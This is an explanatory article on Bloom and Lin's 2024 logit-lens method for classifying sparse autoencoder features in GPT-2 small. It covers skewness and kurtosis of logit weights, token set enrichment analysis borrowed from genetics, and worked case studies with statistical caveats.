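# Classifying sparse autoencoder features with the logit lens: the 2024 method of Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin

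## The post and the ideas it builds on

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* is an informal research post that Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin published in March 2024. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internals produce its outputs, and examines GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Bloom and Lin start from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They propose two ways to find out how a feature affects the model's predictions, both of which need little computation. The first sorts features by simple statistics of their effect on the vocabulary, and the second uses a method from genetics to test whether a feature favours the words on a given list.

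Bloom and Lin address the difficulty of labeling a large number of features. Training an SAE produces features without labels, and the dictionaries they study hold 24,576 features for each of twelve layers, about 295,000 in all. The usual approach is automated interpretation, in which a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description, which is then scored with further prompts. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Most of that was for scoring, because the older test had a model predict the feature's activation at every token and needed prompts of about 24,000 tokens for five examples. EleutherAI's own scoring methods reduced the total to $1,300 with the model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cost argument was therefore much stronger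 when Bloom and Lin wrote than it was four months later. It still had some force because dictionaries had also grown. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) puts one public collection, for two mid-sized Google models, at tens of millions of features.

Activating text shows when a feature switches on but may reveal little about what the feature then does, which is a second reason to look beyond it. In a different model, EleutherAI found a feature that was active on various function words and punctuation marks. The labelling model could not interpret the feature until it was given the tokens the feature promoted most, such as " her", " she" and " herself".

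### Tokens, logits and features

GPT-2 reads and writes text in tokens, which are common words (usually with the space before them) or fragments of rarer ones, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. At each position in a text, the model turns the current token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

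After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. This gives each token a score, called its logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding 5 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

An SAE takes a snapshot of the stream at one layer, a vector x, and does two things with it. The version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out, and that Bloom largely followed, first encodes x into feature activations:

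`f_i(x) = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )_i`

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that are on:

`x ≈ b_dec + Σ f_i(x) · W_dec[i]`

Here `W_dec[i]` is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction, and the two b terms are constant offsets. Training penalizes the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the activations. The second penalty makes the code sparse. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, about 65 of the 24,576 features are active for an average token.

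### Logit weights, with a toy case

A decoder direction is in the same 768-dimensional space as the residual stream, so one can multiply it directly by the unembedding matrix. The product, `W_U · W_dec[feature]`, is a list of 50,257 logit weights, one for each token. Each weight is the amount the feature raises or lowers that token's logit per unit of activation. Bloom and Lin's methods all operate on this list.

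For example, if the stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has four tokens, and a feature's decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6), then the logit weight of " cat", whose row in W_U is (2, 1), is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The table gives the weights of the other three tokens. It also shows what happens when the feature has activation 3 and a later layer responds by writing (−2.4, 0) into the stream.

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit weight | Direct effect at activation 3 | Indirect effect via the later layer | Total |
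|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 6.6 | −4.8 | 1.8 |
| " dog" | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 3.0 | −4.8 | −1.8 |
| " ran" | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| " sat" | (−2, −1) | −2.2 | −6.6 | 4.8 | −1.8 |

Judging by the logit weights, this feature promotes nouns, especially " cat". Its direct effect, which goes straight through the residual stream to the unembedding, does the same. But in this made-up example, its indirect effect, which passes through later attention and MLP layers, cancels the preference for nouns, so the feature ends up favouring " cat" and " ran" equally. The logit weights don't reflect this change because they are the same whether or not the later layer exists.

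The calculation multiplies two weight matrices and doesn't require running text through the model. For a full dictionary of 24,576 features, it takes about 950 billion multiply-and-add steps, or about a second on a modern graphics card. It also covers features so rare that they would activate only a few times in a sample of text.

### Why this is the logit lens

The idea of applying W_U early comes from the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Its author, a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist, was examining the largest version of GPT-2. nostalgebraist treated the stream at intermediate layers as though it were the final one and looked at which tokens ranked highest. They often made sense. When the model had read as far as "aut" in the phrase "an autoregressive", the middle layers predicted "oreceptor" before the later ones predicted the correct "oregressive". In many cases the model's eventual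 answer was already near the top by the middle of the network.

It is not obvious that the logit lens should work. A network could rotate its internal vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, but applying W_U to the intermediate vectors would then give meaningless results. nostalgebraist's explanation was that each layer only adds to the stream, so it is easy for the model to learn to keep the same coordinates throughout, and that the usual penalty on large weights favors spreading a computation over many small steps. nostalgebraist cautioned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

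Bloom and Lin apply the logit lens to a feature's direction, which is the same in every text, whereas nostalgebraist applied it to whole activation vectors, which depend on the text the model is reading. Bricken and colleagues had already computed logit weights for SAE features this way, but their features came from the MLP of a one-layer model, so no later layers followed them. In GPT-2 small, later layers usually do follow, and the calculation leaves out their effects.

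### What the calculation leaves out

The method's main omission is the effect of later layers, which can amplify a feature, convert it into something else or remove it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of removal in some MLP neurons and attention heads, which seem to read information from the stream and write back its negative, freeing the space for other uses. A feature may also serve mainly as input to later layers, in which case its logit weights could be close to noise. Bloom and Lin warn against over-interpreting the direct effect and leave the question of how far it can mislead to future work. Others have since measured such failures. A newer technique, the Jacobian lens, does account for later layers. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's walkthrough of the method, explains that it does this by averaging over about 1,000 prompts, so it no longer has the convenience of working from weights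 alone.

The final normalization matters less. It subtracts the stream's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale to each dimension. The subtraction and the learned scale are the same for every text, so one can fold them into W_U. The divisor, however, depends on everything else in the stream at that position. Elhage and colleagues write that layer norm can merge into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". In the toy case, activation 3 puts " cat" ahead of " dog" by 3.6 logits, which multiplies the odds between them by about 37. If the normalization divides the stream by 10, the gap shrinks to 0.36 and the odds change by a factor of only 1.4. The division preserves the order of the tokens and the shape of the distribution, which is mostly what Bloom and Lin use, but it changes the size of the effect in any actual sentence.

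Bricken and colleagues also note that a feature might be active only where other features have already made the tokens it promotes very unlikely, so that it has no effect on the prediction. They ruled this out for the features they studied closely by switching them off and observing that the predictions changed, a check that Bloom and Lin did not run.

### One matrix for reading and writing

GPT-2 also has tied embeddings, which means that it converts input tokens into vectors and scores output tokens with the same matrix, transposed for the second step. This design is awkward in some ways. Elhage and colleagues point out that the direct path from embedding to unembedding is useful for storing which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so the unembedding should not be expected to be the inverse of the embedding. With a single shared matrix, the direct path must give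 "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama" (normalization aside), because both scores come from the same pair of vectors, and the layers in between have to produce any difference between the two scores.

Tying makes logit weights ambiguous. In the toy case, a tied model would add (2, 1) to the stream whenever it read " cat". The feature's direction, (0.8, 0.6), points almost the same way. So a high logit weight on " cat" could mean that the feature predicts " cat" as the next token, or only that it indicates the model has just read " cat". Bloom and Lin cite the tied embedding as one reason to interpret their results cautiously.

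It is hard to say how serious this ambiguity is at layer 8. nostalgebraist found that intermediate layers viewed through the lens "almost never look like the input", which is reassuring. But an addendum to the same post showed that some input tokens, such as "plasma", remain visible through the network. I think these findings together suggest, but don't prove, that the ambiguity affects some features much more than others.

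### Where the features came from

Bloom did the work in the winter 2023-24 cohort of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a mentoring programme for AI safety research, with support from the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Bloom, a former computational biologist, often compared SAEs to DNA sequencing, which partly explains why the method uses a statistical test from genetics.

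The features come from twelve SAEs, one for each layer, that Bloom had released the month before in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, February 2024). Each SAE has 24,576 features, 32 times the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Training one took about three hours and 300 million tokens of web text.

Bloom reports that the layer 8 SAE reconstructs 92.57% of the variance in the residual stream. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction raises the model's loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) from about 3.3 to 3.45. This is equivalent to giving the correct token about 14% less probability. The loss is highest for layer 11, at 3.57. One reader of the release objected that a rise of 0.3 is roughly the gap between a model with 410 million parameters and one with 2.8 billion. Another replied that differences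 in data and tokens make the comparison unreliable. Bloom, who had called the results "pretty good", conceded that he should have said they were pretty good compared with the team's earlier results.

A different reader reran the evaluation and got much worse results, including a loss of 4.38 at layer 7 where Bloom got 3.45. The reader had used passages longer than the 128 tokens Bloom trained and tested on, and the reconstructions deteriorate quickly beyond that length. With passages cut to 128 tokens, the reader reproduced Bloom's results. Logit weights are computed without any text, so the problem does not affect them directly, but it limits the claim that these dictionaries describe GPT-2 small in general.

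In the release post, Bloom also admits an error in the training code. SAEs tend to accumulate dead features, which never activate and so never learn. A technique called ghost gradients is meant to revive them by computing an exponential of each dead feature's input and nudging the feature towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. Bloom's code applied a ReLU before the exponential. A dead feature's input is negative, so the ReLU turned it into zero, the exponential turned that into one, and the encoder got no signal about which way to move. After further experiments, Bloom concluded that the SAEs were "still quite good", and that the later layers had few dead features simply because the dictionaries were smaller than in previous runs. Every feature at layer 8 was alive anyway, but a fifth were dead in layers 0 and 2, so the bug is more of a concern there.

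Lin contributed Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internals of language models. According to Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, it began in summer 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons and was for a while a game in which players wrote explanations of them, before Bloom steered it towards serving researchers in early 2024. Lin responded to the February release by uploading data for roughly the first 3,000 features of every layer, and the rest followed. Each feature has a dashboard showing the passages that activate it most, how often it fires, a histogram of its logit weights, and the tokens with the highest and lowest weights. GPT-3.5 also wrote explanations of the features, though *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) called them "not currently amazing". The site still hosted Bloom's SAEs in November 2026, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) used its explanations as a baseline.

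Bloom and Lin picked layer 8 for their analysis "for no particular reason". Each SAE takes the residual stream just before the layer it is numbered for as input, so these features come after eight of the model's twelve layers.

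## Sorting features by the shape of their logit weights

A feature has 50,257 logit weights, but a Neuronpedia dashboard lists only the ten highest and the ten lowest. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin describe the shape of the full distribution with three standard statistics.

### Three statistics

If w_t is the logit weight of token t and V is 50,257, the mean and the three statistics are:

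`μ = (1/V) Σ w_t`

`standard deviation σ = √( (1/V) Σ (w_t − μ)² )`

`skewness = (1/V) Σ ((w_t − μ)/σ)³`

`kurtosis = (1/V) Σ ((w_t − μ)/σ)⁴`

The standard deviation measures how far the weights spread out, and so how strongly a unit of activation separates some tokens from others. Skewness uses the third power, which keeps the sign, so it is positive when the tokens far from the mean are mostly above it and negative when they are mostly below. Bloom and Lin describe it as how "shifted" a distribution is, which is a little loose, because adding the same amount to every weight would shift the distribution without changing its skewness. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, which discards the sign and strongly emphasizes extreme values. A normal distribution has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3.

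The higher the power, the fewer tokens it takes to change the result. One token 20 standard deviations above the mean adds about 8,000/50,257, or 0.16, to the skewness and about 160,000/50,257, or 3.2, to the kurtosis, which is enough to double the normal distribution's kurtosis of 3. It hardly changes the standard deviation. Kurtosis can therefore reveal a feature that acts on a handful of tokens, while a large standard deviation usually means a feature moves much of the vocabulary.

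### The usual shape

For most features, Bloom and Lin see a roughly normal distribution of logit weights with some outliers, and the outliers often form a recognizable group. In their example, feature 6649, the highest-weighted tokens suggest a theme of statistics. The lowest-weighted tokens have no obvious theme, which Bloom and Lin describe as common.

If a feature's direction is unrelated to most of the vocabulary, its logit weights should form a bell curve. Each weight is a sum of 768 products, and sums of many small, unrelated terms tend towards a normal distribution.

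Bricken and colleagues had already described this shape for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Most of its weights formed a large peak around zero, and a much smaller peak far to the right contained tokens that help spell Arabic characters. In a second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, they found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. Both features raised the logits of Arabic tokens, but the weights in their central peaks were largely uncorrelated. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the central peak is interference. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions separate, so each feature slightly changes the logits of unrelated tokens. If this is right, most of a typical histogram is noise, and the useful information is in the tokens outside the central peak.

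### Four types of feature

Other features have histograms that lean to one side, have a thick tail or have two separate peaks. To find them, Bloom and Lin plotted the layer 8 features by skewness and the logarithm of kurtosis, and coloured each point by its standard deviation. They then inspected features from different parts of the plot and described four types.

| Type | Criteria | Apparent effect |
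|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, with low standard deviation | Promotes one token or a few, such as those that close a bracket or a quotation |
| Partition | High standard deviation, right skew, low kurtosis | Divides the vocabulary by whether a token starts with a space and whether it has a capital |
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07 | Promotes a recognizable set, such as digits, tokens in all capitals or one form of verb |
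| Suppression | Negative skew, low kurtosis | Perhaps suppresses a set of tokens |

The summary at the top of the post lists only three types. It leaves out local context features and gives tokens with a closing bracket as an example of what prediction features promote. This is understandable, since local context features sit in the top right corner of the plot, where skewness and kurtosis are both high. They look like prediction features that promote very few tokens.

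Bloom and Lin were somewhat surprised that the two peaks of partition features corresponded to spaces and capitals. But these distinctions matter a great deal in GPT-2, because a common word can have four separate tokens, such as " token", "token", " Token" and "Token", and the choice between them depends on the surrounding text. A token with a leading space normally starts a new word, while one without it may continue a word or follow a line break or an opening bracket.

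Feature 4467, a partition feature, shows why the full distribution can be more informative than a list of top tokens. On Neuronpedia, its ten highest-weighted tokens include "nor" (1.32), "facebook", "sorry", "united" and "john", and its ten lowest include " Clause" (−0.94), " Coalition", " Labour" and " Bill". Neither list has a common theme in meaning, but the highest tokens are all lower case with no leading space, while the lowest all start with a space and a capital letter. When Bloom and Lin coloured the histogram by whether each token starts with a space, the colours matched the two peaks, with the tokens that lack a space in the peak at higher weights.

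Two language models have also labelled this feature on Neuronpedia from the text that activates it. GPT-3.5's label is "paragraph separators that come in pairs", and GPT-4o-mini's is "numerical values or dates within the text". Neither label mentions spaces. The first might be partly right, because the word after a paragraph break has no space before it, but that word usually starts with a capital letter and the feature's top tokens don't.

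### Why the statistics separate the types

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not part of the post, shows why these types end up in different parts of the plot. By Bloom and Lin's count, 33,135 of GPT-2's tokens start with a space. The other 17,122, or 34%, do not. Suppose that a feature gives one weight to every token without a space and a lower weight to every token with one. If p is the share of tokens with the higher weight, then

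`skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))`

`kurtosis = 1 + skewness²`

With p = 0.34, the skewness is +0.67 and the kurtosis is 1.45. The distance between the two weights affects only the standard deviation, not the skewness or kurtosis. No distribution can have a kurtosis below 1 + skewness², so a perfectly clean split lies on the bottom edge of the region that features can occupy in the plot.

Real features are noisier, so the next table starts from normally distributed logit weights with a standard deviation of 1, then raises the weights of a chosen group of tokens by a fixed amount. The count of 1,691 digit tokens again comes from Bloom and Lin.

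| Tokens raised | Amount | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 17,122 without a leading space | 3 | 1.74 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| 33,135 with a leading space | 3 | 1.74 | −0.37 | 2.3 |
| 1,691 digit tokens | 3 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 4.3 |
| 10 tokens | 20 | 1.04 | 1.4 | 30 |

These cases resemble the post's types fairly well. Moving a third of the vocabulary gives a large standard deviation and a kurtosis below that of a normal distribution, as in a partition feature. Raising the digits gives a modest standard deviation and a longer right tail, as in a prediction feature. Raising ten tokens by a large amount barely affects the standard deviation but multiplies the kurtosis by ten, placing the feature in the corner where Bloom and Lin found the bracket-closing features.

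The calculation also gives some support to using high skewness to identify prediction features. Symmetric noise can only bring skewness closer to zero, so the skewness of a plain split by leading space can never exceed 0.67, and the limit for the digits is 5.2. A feature with a skewness of 2 must therefore separate tokens more selectively than a split by leading space does.

Skewness and kurtosis indicate roughly how many tokens a feature favours, but not which ones. Bloom and Lin count 16,777 tokens that start with a capital letter, almost the same number as those without a leading space. A clean split between capitalised tokens and the rest has skewness 0.70 and kurtosis 1.50, which in practice would be indistinguishable from the values for a split by leading space. Telling the two apart requires looking at the tokens or, as Bloom and Lin go on to do, testing the feature against lists of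 tokens.

### The doubtful boundary between partition and suppression

If the first example is reversed, so that the 66% of tokens with a leading space get the higher weight, the skewness becomes −0.67 and the kurtosis stays at 1.45. Under the post's criteria, the feature is then a suppression feature instead of a partition feature, even though it separates the same two groups of tokens.

Only differences between logits affect the output probabilities, so raising one group of tokens by 3 is the same as lowering the rest of the vocabulary by 3. It therefore doesn't help to ask whether a feature is "really" promoting one group or suppressing the other. When the logit weights split cleanly into two groups, the sign of the skewness shows only whether the smaller group is above or below the larger one.

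Bloom had doubts about this boundary too, writing "I don't know if there's a clear boundary". The post suggests that suppression features might be partition features that apply in narrower contexts and so suppress a more specific set of tokens. This is hard to reconcile with their low kurtosis if the set is at all small. If a feature shifts one group of tokens by a fixed amount and the weights are otherwise normally distributed, the kurtosis falls below 3 only when the group contains between 21% and 79% of the vocabulary, or at least about 10,600 tokens. Lowering only the 1,691 digit tokens by 3 standard deviations would give a skewness of −0.56 and a kurtosis of 4.3, which is not low. Real features can shift several groups by different amounts, and the post doesn't define "low", but the most natural reading of the criteria is that many of the suppression features are partition features with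 the sign reversed.

### The neurons that suggested the types

The names and the statistics come from work on individual neurons. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is, so it has logit weights, just as an SAE feature does.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained from different random seeds end up with the same neurons. They studied five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For every neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the other version's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the remainder was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed, compared with about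 4% in GPT-2 small.

When they looked at the logit weights of the universal neurons, they found three recurring patterns:

- Prediction neurons promote a related set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. These neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew.
- Suppression neurons lower a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket. They have high kurtosis and negative skew.
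- Partition neurons raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, which gives their logit weights a high variance.

Bloom and Lin use "suppression" differently from Gurnee and colleagues, whose suppression neurons have high kurtosis because they act on a small set of tokens. Bloom and Lin's suppression features have low kurtosis. They report the earlier definition correctly but don't comment on the change. The partition types don't quite match either. The partition neuron that Gurnee and colleagues chose as their example promotes tokens that start with a space. If its split is reasonably clean, its skew is negative, and it would be a suppression feature under Bloom and Lin's criteria.

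Depth may explain part of the difference. Gurnee and colleagues found that in all five versions of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become steadily more common after about the middle of the model, with a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. They found largely the same pattern in five models from the Pythia family, which they tested to check whether GPT-2's tied embeddings were responsible. If GPT-2 small behaves like GPT-2 medium, layer 8 is probably too early for many strong suppression neurons to have acted. This is only a guess, because a feature of the residual stream need not correspond to the output of any one neuron.

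Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons are much more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before a year. They think these neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several imperfect neurons promoting or suppressing the same set combine into a better-calibrated estimate. If this is right, an active suppression neuron or feature is not evidence that the model has ruled those tokens out.

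A component whose logit weights have a low standard deviation can still be important. For example, one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the least varied logit weights of any neuron in the model, but one of the longest output vectors. The final normalization divides by the size of the residual stream, so a long vector that favours no token can still shrink all the differences between logits. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron at high values, the model became less certain, but the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. Bloom and Lin leave features that barely align with the unembedding matrix to future work.

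### Two scales for the same statistics

Bloom and Lin's logit weights are raw products. Gurnee and colleagues also use the raw product to describe their three types, but their statistics by layer use cosine similarity, which divides each product by the lengths of both vectors. Dividing by the length of the neuron's vector rescales the whole list without changing its skewness or kurtosis, but dividing by the length of each token's vector can change them. At the same angle, a token whose vector is twice as long gets twice the raw weight, so long token vectors can create outliers that disappear under cosine similarity, though the raw product is the better guide to what happens to the logits.

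The post may not use one scale throughout. Its accompanying notebook, reposted on a Korean blog by 이게될까 (2024) in *SAE tutorial*, uses the raw product for layer 8 but cosine similarity for its plots of all twelve layers. The range of 0.03 to 0.07 that Bloom and Lin give for prediction features also looks more like cosine similarity. Cosines between unrelated directions in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√768, or 0.036. Raw weights seem to be several times larger. Feature 4467's weights run from −0.94 to 1.32, and the reposted notebook gives the first feature in its table a standard deviation of 0.19. (That figure is probably from layer 0, because the loading code in the repost requests the layer 0 dictionary for every layer.) Anyone reusing the range would need to check which scale their own numbers are on.

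### What the sorting leaves open

That range is the only numerical criterion in the post, and Bloom acknowledges that the types have no exact thresholds. The notebook selects features with a skewness above 3 for inspection. It also includes cut-offs of 0.65 for skewness and 0.04 for standard deviation, but these are switched off. The notebook's values look more like settings for browsing features than definitions of the types.

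Without thresholds, one can't count the features of each type, and Bloom gives no proportions. An ordinary feature like 6649 might be a weak prediction feature, because it has a few related outliers, or it might belong to none of the four types. Most features have roughly this shape, so it is unclear whether the scheme covers most of the dictionary or only its unusual features. The post's appendix plots skewness and kurtosis for every layer of GPT-2 small, but Bloom did not study the other layers in detail, or any other model.

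## Testing features against lists of tokens

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* introduces token set enrichment analysis (TSEA), which tests whether the tokens in a list, such as all those written in capitals, have unusually high or low logit weights for a feature. Bloom and Lin compare it to probing in reverse. Ordinary probing trains a classifier to separate labelled examples, whereas TSEA starts with a feature that already separates tokens and is used to find the label.

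### Gene set enrichment analysis

Biologists comparing diseased and healthy tissue often measure thousands of genes and rank them by how much their activity differs. Looking only at the top of the ranking can miss a small change shared by many genes. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005), in *Gene set enrichment analysis*, give the example of muscle from people with diabetes, in which the genes for one energy-producing process were only 20% less active on average. Their method, GSEA, tests a whole set of related genes together.

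GSEA also gave more repeatable results than analyzing single genes did. Subramanian and colleagues took the 100 genes most closely associated with poor survival in each of two lung cancer studies, and only 12 genes were on both lists. But about half of the gene sets GSEA identified were the same in both studies.

GSEA gives each set a score, estimates how often chance would produce a score that high, and corrects for the number of sets tested, but Bloom and Lin use only the score.

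### The score, with ten tokens

To compute the score, the method ranks the vocabulary by logit weight and keeps a running total from the top of the ranking down. The total goes up at each token on the list and down at every other token. The score is the total's value, positive or negative, at the point where it is furthest from zero.

The post does not give the size of the steps. In the original version of GSEA they are equal, so if n of the N tokens are on the list:

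`running total = (listed tokens so far)/n − (other tokens so far)/(N − n)`

Suppose there are ten tokens and the three on the list have ranks 1, 2 and 5. Each listed token adds 1/3 and each other token subtracts 1/7.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/7 | −1/7 | +1/3 | −1/7 | −1/7 | −1/7 | −1/7 | −1/7 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |

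The total peaks at rank 5, so the score is 0.71. The score would be 1 if the listed tokens were in the top three places and −1 if they were in the bottom three. Because the steps are equal, only the order of the tokens affects the score, so a feature that raises every digit slightly can score as highly as one that raises them a lot.

A known weakness of equal steps is that listed tokens clustered in the middle of the ranking can score highly, even though the feature neither promotes nor suppresses them. Listed tokens at ranks 4, 5 and 6, for example, would score 0.57. Subramanian and colleagues found the same problem in real data and responded by giving larger steps to genes that differ more between the two groups. For one set of immune genes clustered mid-list, this changed the p-value (the probability that chance would produce such a high score) from 0.023 to 0.54. Bloom and Lin don't mention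 any such weighting, but as another safeguard they plot the logit weights of listed and unlisted tokens separately for any feature that scores highly.

### Capitals and verbs

Bloom and Lin ran the test on the 5,000 layer 8 features with the highest skewness, about a fifth of the total, to keep the plots manageable. This choice favours features that strongly promote a few tokens and probably excludes every suppression feature.

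Bloom and Lin made their first lists with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For verbs, they used a part-of-speech tagger from NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The last column of the table, which is not from the post, gives the average absolute score that each list would get if its tokens fell at random places in the ranking and the steps were equal.

| List | Tokens | Average score at random |
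|---|---|---|
| Starts with a space | 33,135 | 0.008 |
| Starts with a capital letter | 16,777 | 0.008 |
| All capitals | 2,775 | 0.017 |
| All digits | 1,691 | 0.021 |
| Punctuation | 529 | 0.038 |
| Verbs, past participle | 2,007 | 0.020 |
| Verbs, "-ing" form | 1,873 | 0.020 |
| Verbs, base form | 413 | 0.043 |
| Verbs, past tense | 216 | 0.059 |

The list of punctuation tokens seems to leave out all punctuation that follows a space. The post gives " )", with a leading space, as an example of punctuation. But GPT-2's vocabulary file writes a leading space as the letter Ġ, and the punctuation pattern in the notebook that 이게될까 reposted rejects any token containing a letter.

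For feature 89, the score was more accurate than the impression given by the top ten tokens on its Neuronpedia dashboard. The feature scored highly for tokens in all capitals, but the top ten were pairs of capital letters with a space in front, which had suggested something narrower. Bloom and Lin plotted the full distribution and saw that the feature raised the logits of many different all-capitals tokens. Bloom also read the passages that activate it and thought that it improved predictions before a wider range of capitalised text.

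Feature 5382 had the highest score on any of the verb lists, for "-ing" forms such as " having" and " including". Bloom looked for a more specific theme in the top ten tokens and didn't find one, so the list seems to describe the feature well. Some listed tokens still had low weights in the plot. The lowest included " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the tagger had wrongly classed as verbs, so the feature was more accurate than the list. Bloom and Lin had expected some errors like this because the tagger was designed for words in sentences, and a single token gives it much less information.

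Feature 18006 scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs. Most English verbs use the same form for both, so these scores do not show that the feature promotes two kinds of verb. The tagger put " pledged" on one list and " remained" on the other, although either word could be on either list. Bloom notes that only verbs with two distinct forms, such as "began" and "begun" or "saw" and "seen", could show whether a feature prefers one kind, but did not run that test. We can safely conclude only that feature 18006 promotes past forms in general.

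GSEA's leading-edge analysis might have helped here. Subramanian and colleagues define a set's leading edge as the members that appear at or before the point where the running total peaks. In one cancer dataset, three gene sets with different names had leading edges of 16, 11 and 13 genes, with four genes in common, which pointed to a single pathway. For feature 5382, the leading edge would probably have left out " Viking" automatically. For feature 18006, it would have shown which verbs produced each score and whether most of them had a single past form.

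### Boys' and girls' names

Many GPT-2 features seemed sexist to Bloom, so he tested them against the 300 most common American boys' names and the 300 most common girls' names. Some features scored highly on both lists, as expected of features for names in general. More features favoured only girls' names than only boys' names, although Bloom and Lin judge this from a plot and give no counts.

Feature 2896 scored much higher for boys' names than for girls'. In a case study headed "A Patriarchy Feature?", Bloom concluded that it isn't really a feature for names. Common boys' names were not the tokens it promoted most, and it also promoted titles such as "Mr". Unusually, the ten tokens it suppressed most also had a clear theme, a strong association with women. In text, the feature often activates on punctuation that comes after "he" or "his". It might be better described as separating male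 from female terms after a mention of a man, with boys' names among the male terms. It scored high for boys' names because they were the closest list available for detecting this gender distinction.

Feature 18206 favoured girls' names, and the promoted tokens support the score, since several that were not on the list, such as " Nicole" and " Louise", are also girls' names. However, the feature often activates on a girl's name that the model has just read, and most strongly on the second piece of a name that the tokenizer has split. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Carole" into " Car" and "ole", and the feature activates on "ole" there but not when "ole" appears by itself. It also activates on " Carol", which is a single token.

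If the logit weights were a prediction, this feature would be predicting another girl's name immediately after the first, which rarely comes next. Bloom suspects that the feature helps to assemble the pieces of a name into one representation, and that its logit weights are a result of GPT-2's tied embeddings. TSEA uses the same logit weights, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### How high is a high score?

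Bloom and Lin label the three highest-scoring features for each list on a Manhattan plot, a type of chart from genetics with one point per test. They write that elevated points represent "statistically significant results", but they calculate no p-values and set no significance threshold. They give the vertical axis as −log10(enrichment score), which would put the highest scores at the bottom. This may be a slip, because geneticists normally plot −log10(p-value), and a smaller p-value means stronger evidence. The scatter plots in 이게될까's copy of the notebook use −ln(1 − score), which rises with the score.

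The usual way to get a p-value is a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times, recalculates the score each time, and counts how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. The ten-token example is small enough to check every arrangement. There are 120 ways to place three tokens in ten ranks, and in 10 of them all three are in the top five, which gives a score of at least 0.71. The p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

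A low p-value means less when there are many tests. With 5,000 features and the eleven lists in the case studies, there are 55,000 combinations, and about 2,750 of them would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The false discovery rate accounts for this by estimating the share of reported results that are false. If 100 combinations pass a threshold and chance would produce 10, the rate is about 10%. Subramanian and colleagues accept rates of up to 25% because they use GSEA to generate hypotheses. They had previously used a correction designed to avoid even one false positive, which was so strict that it often left no results.

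For TSEA, however, shuffling the tokens would be easy but not very informative. With equal steps, the score is a standard quantity called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and an approximate p-value comes from a formula:

`p ≈ 2 · exp(−2 · score² · n(N − n)/N)`

For the "-ing" list, even a score of 0.1 has a p-value far below one in a trillion, so it would remain significant after correcting for 55,000 tests. The name features' scores are even further from what chance would produce. The notebook labels a feature only if its two transformed scores differ by more than 2.9, which requires a score of roughly 0.9 on one of the lists. A list of 300 tokens at random ranks would score about 0.05 on average.

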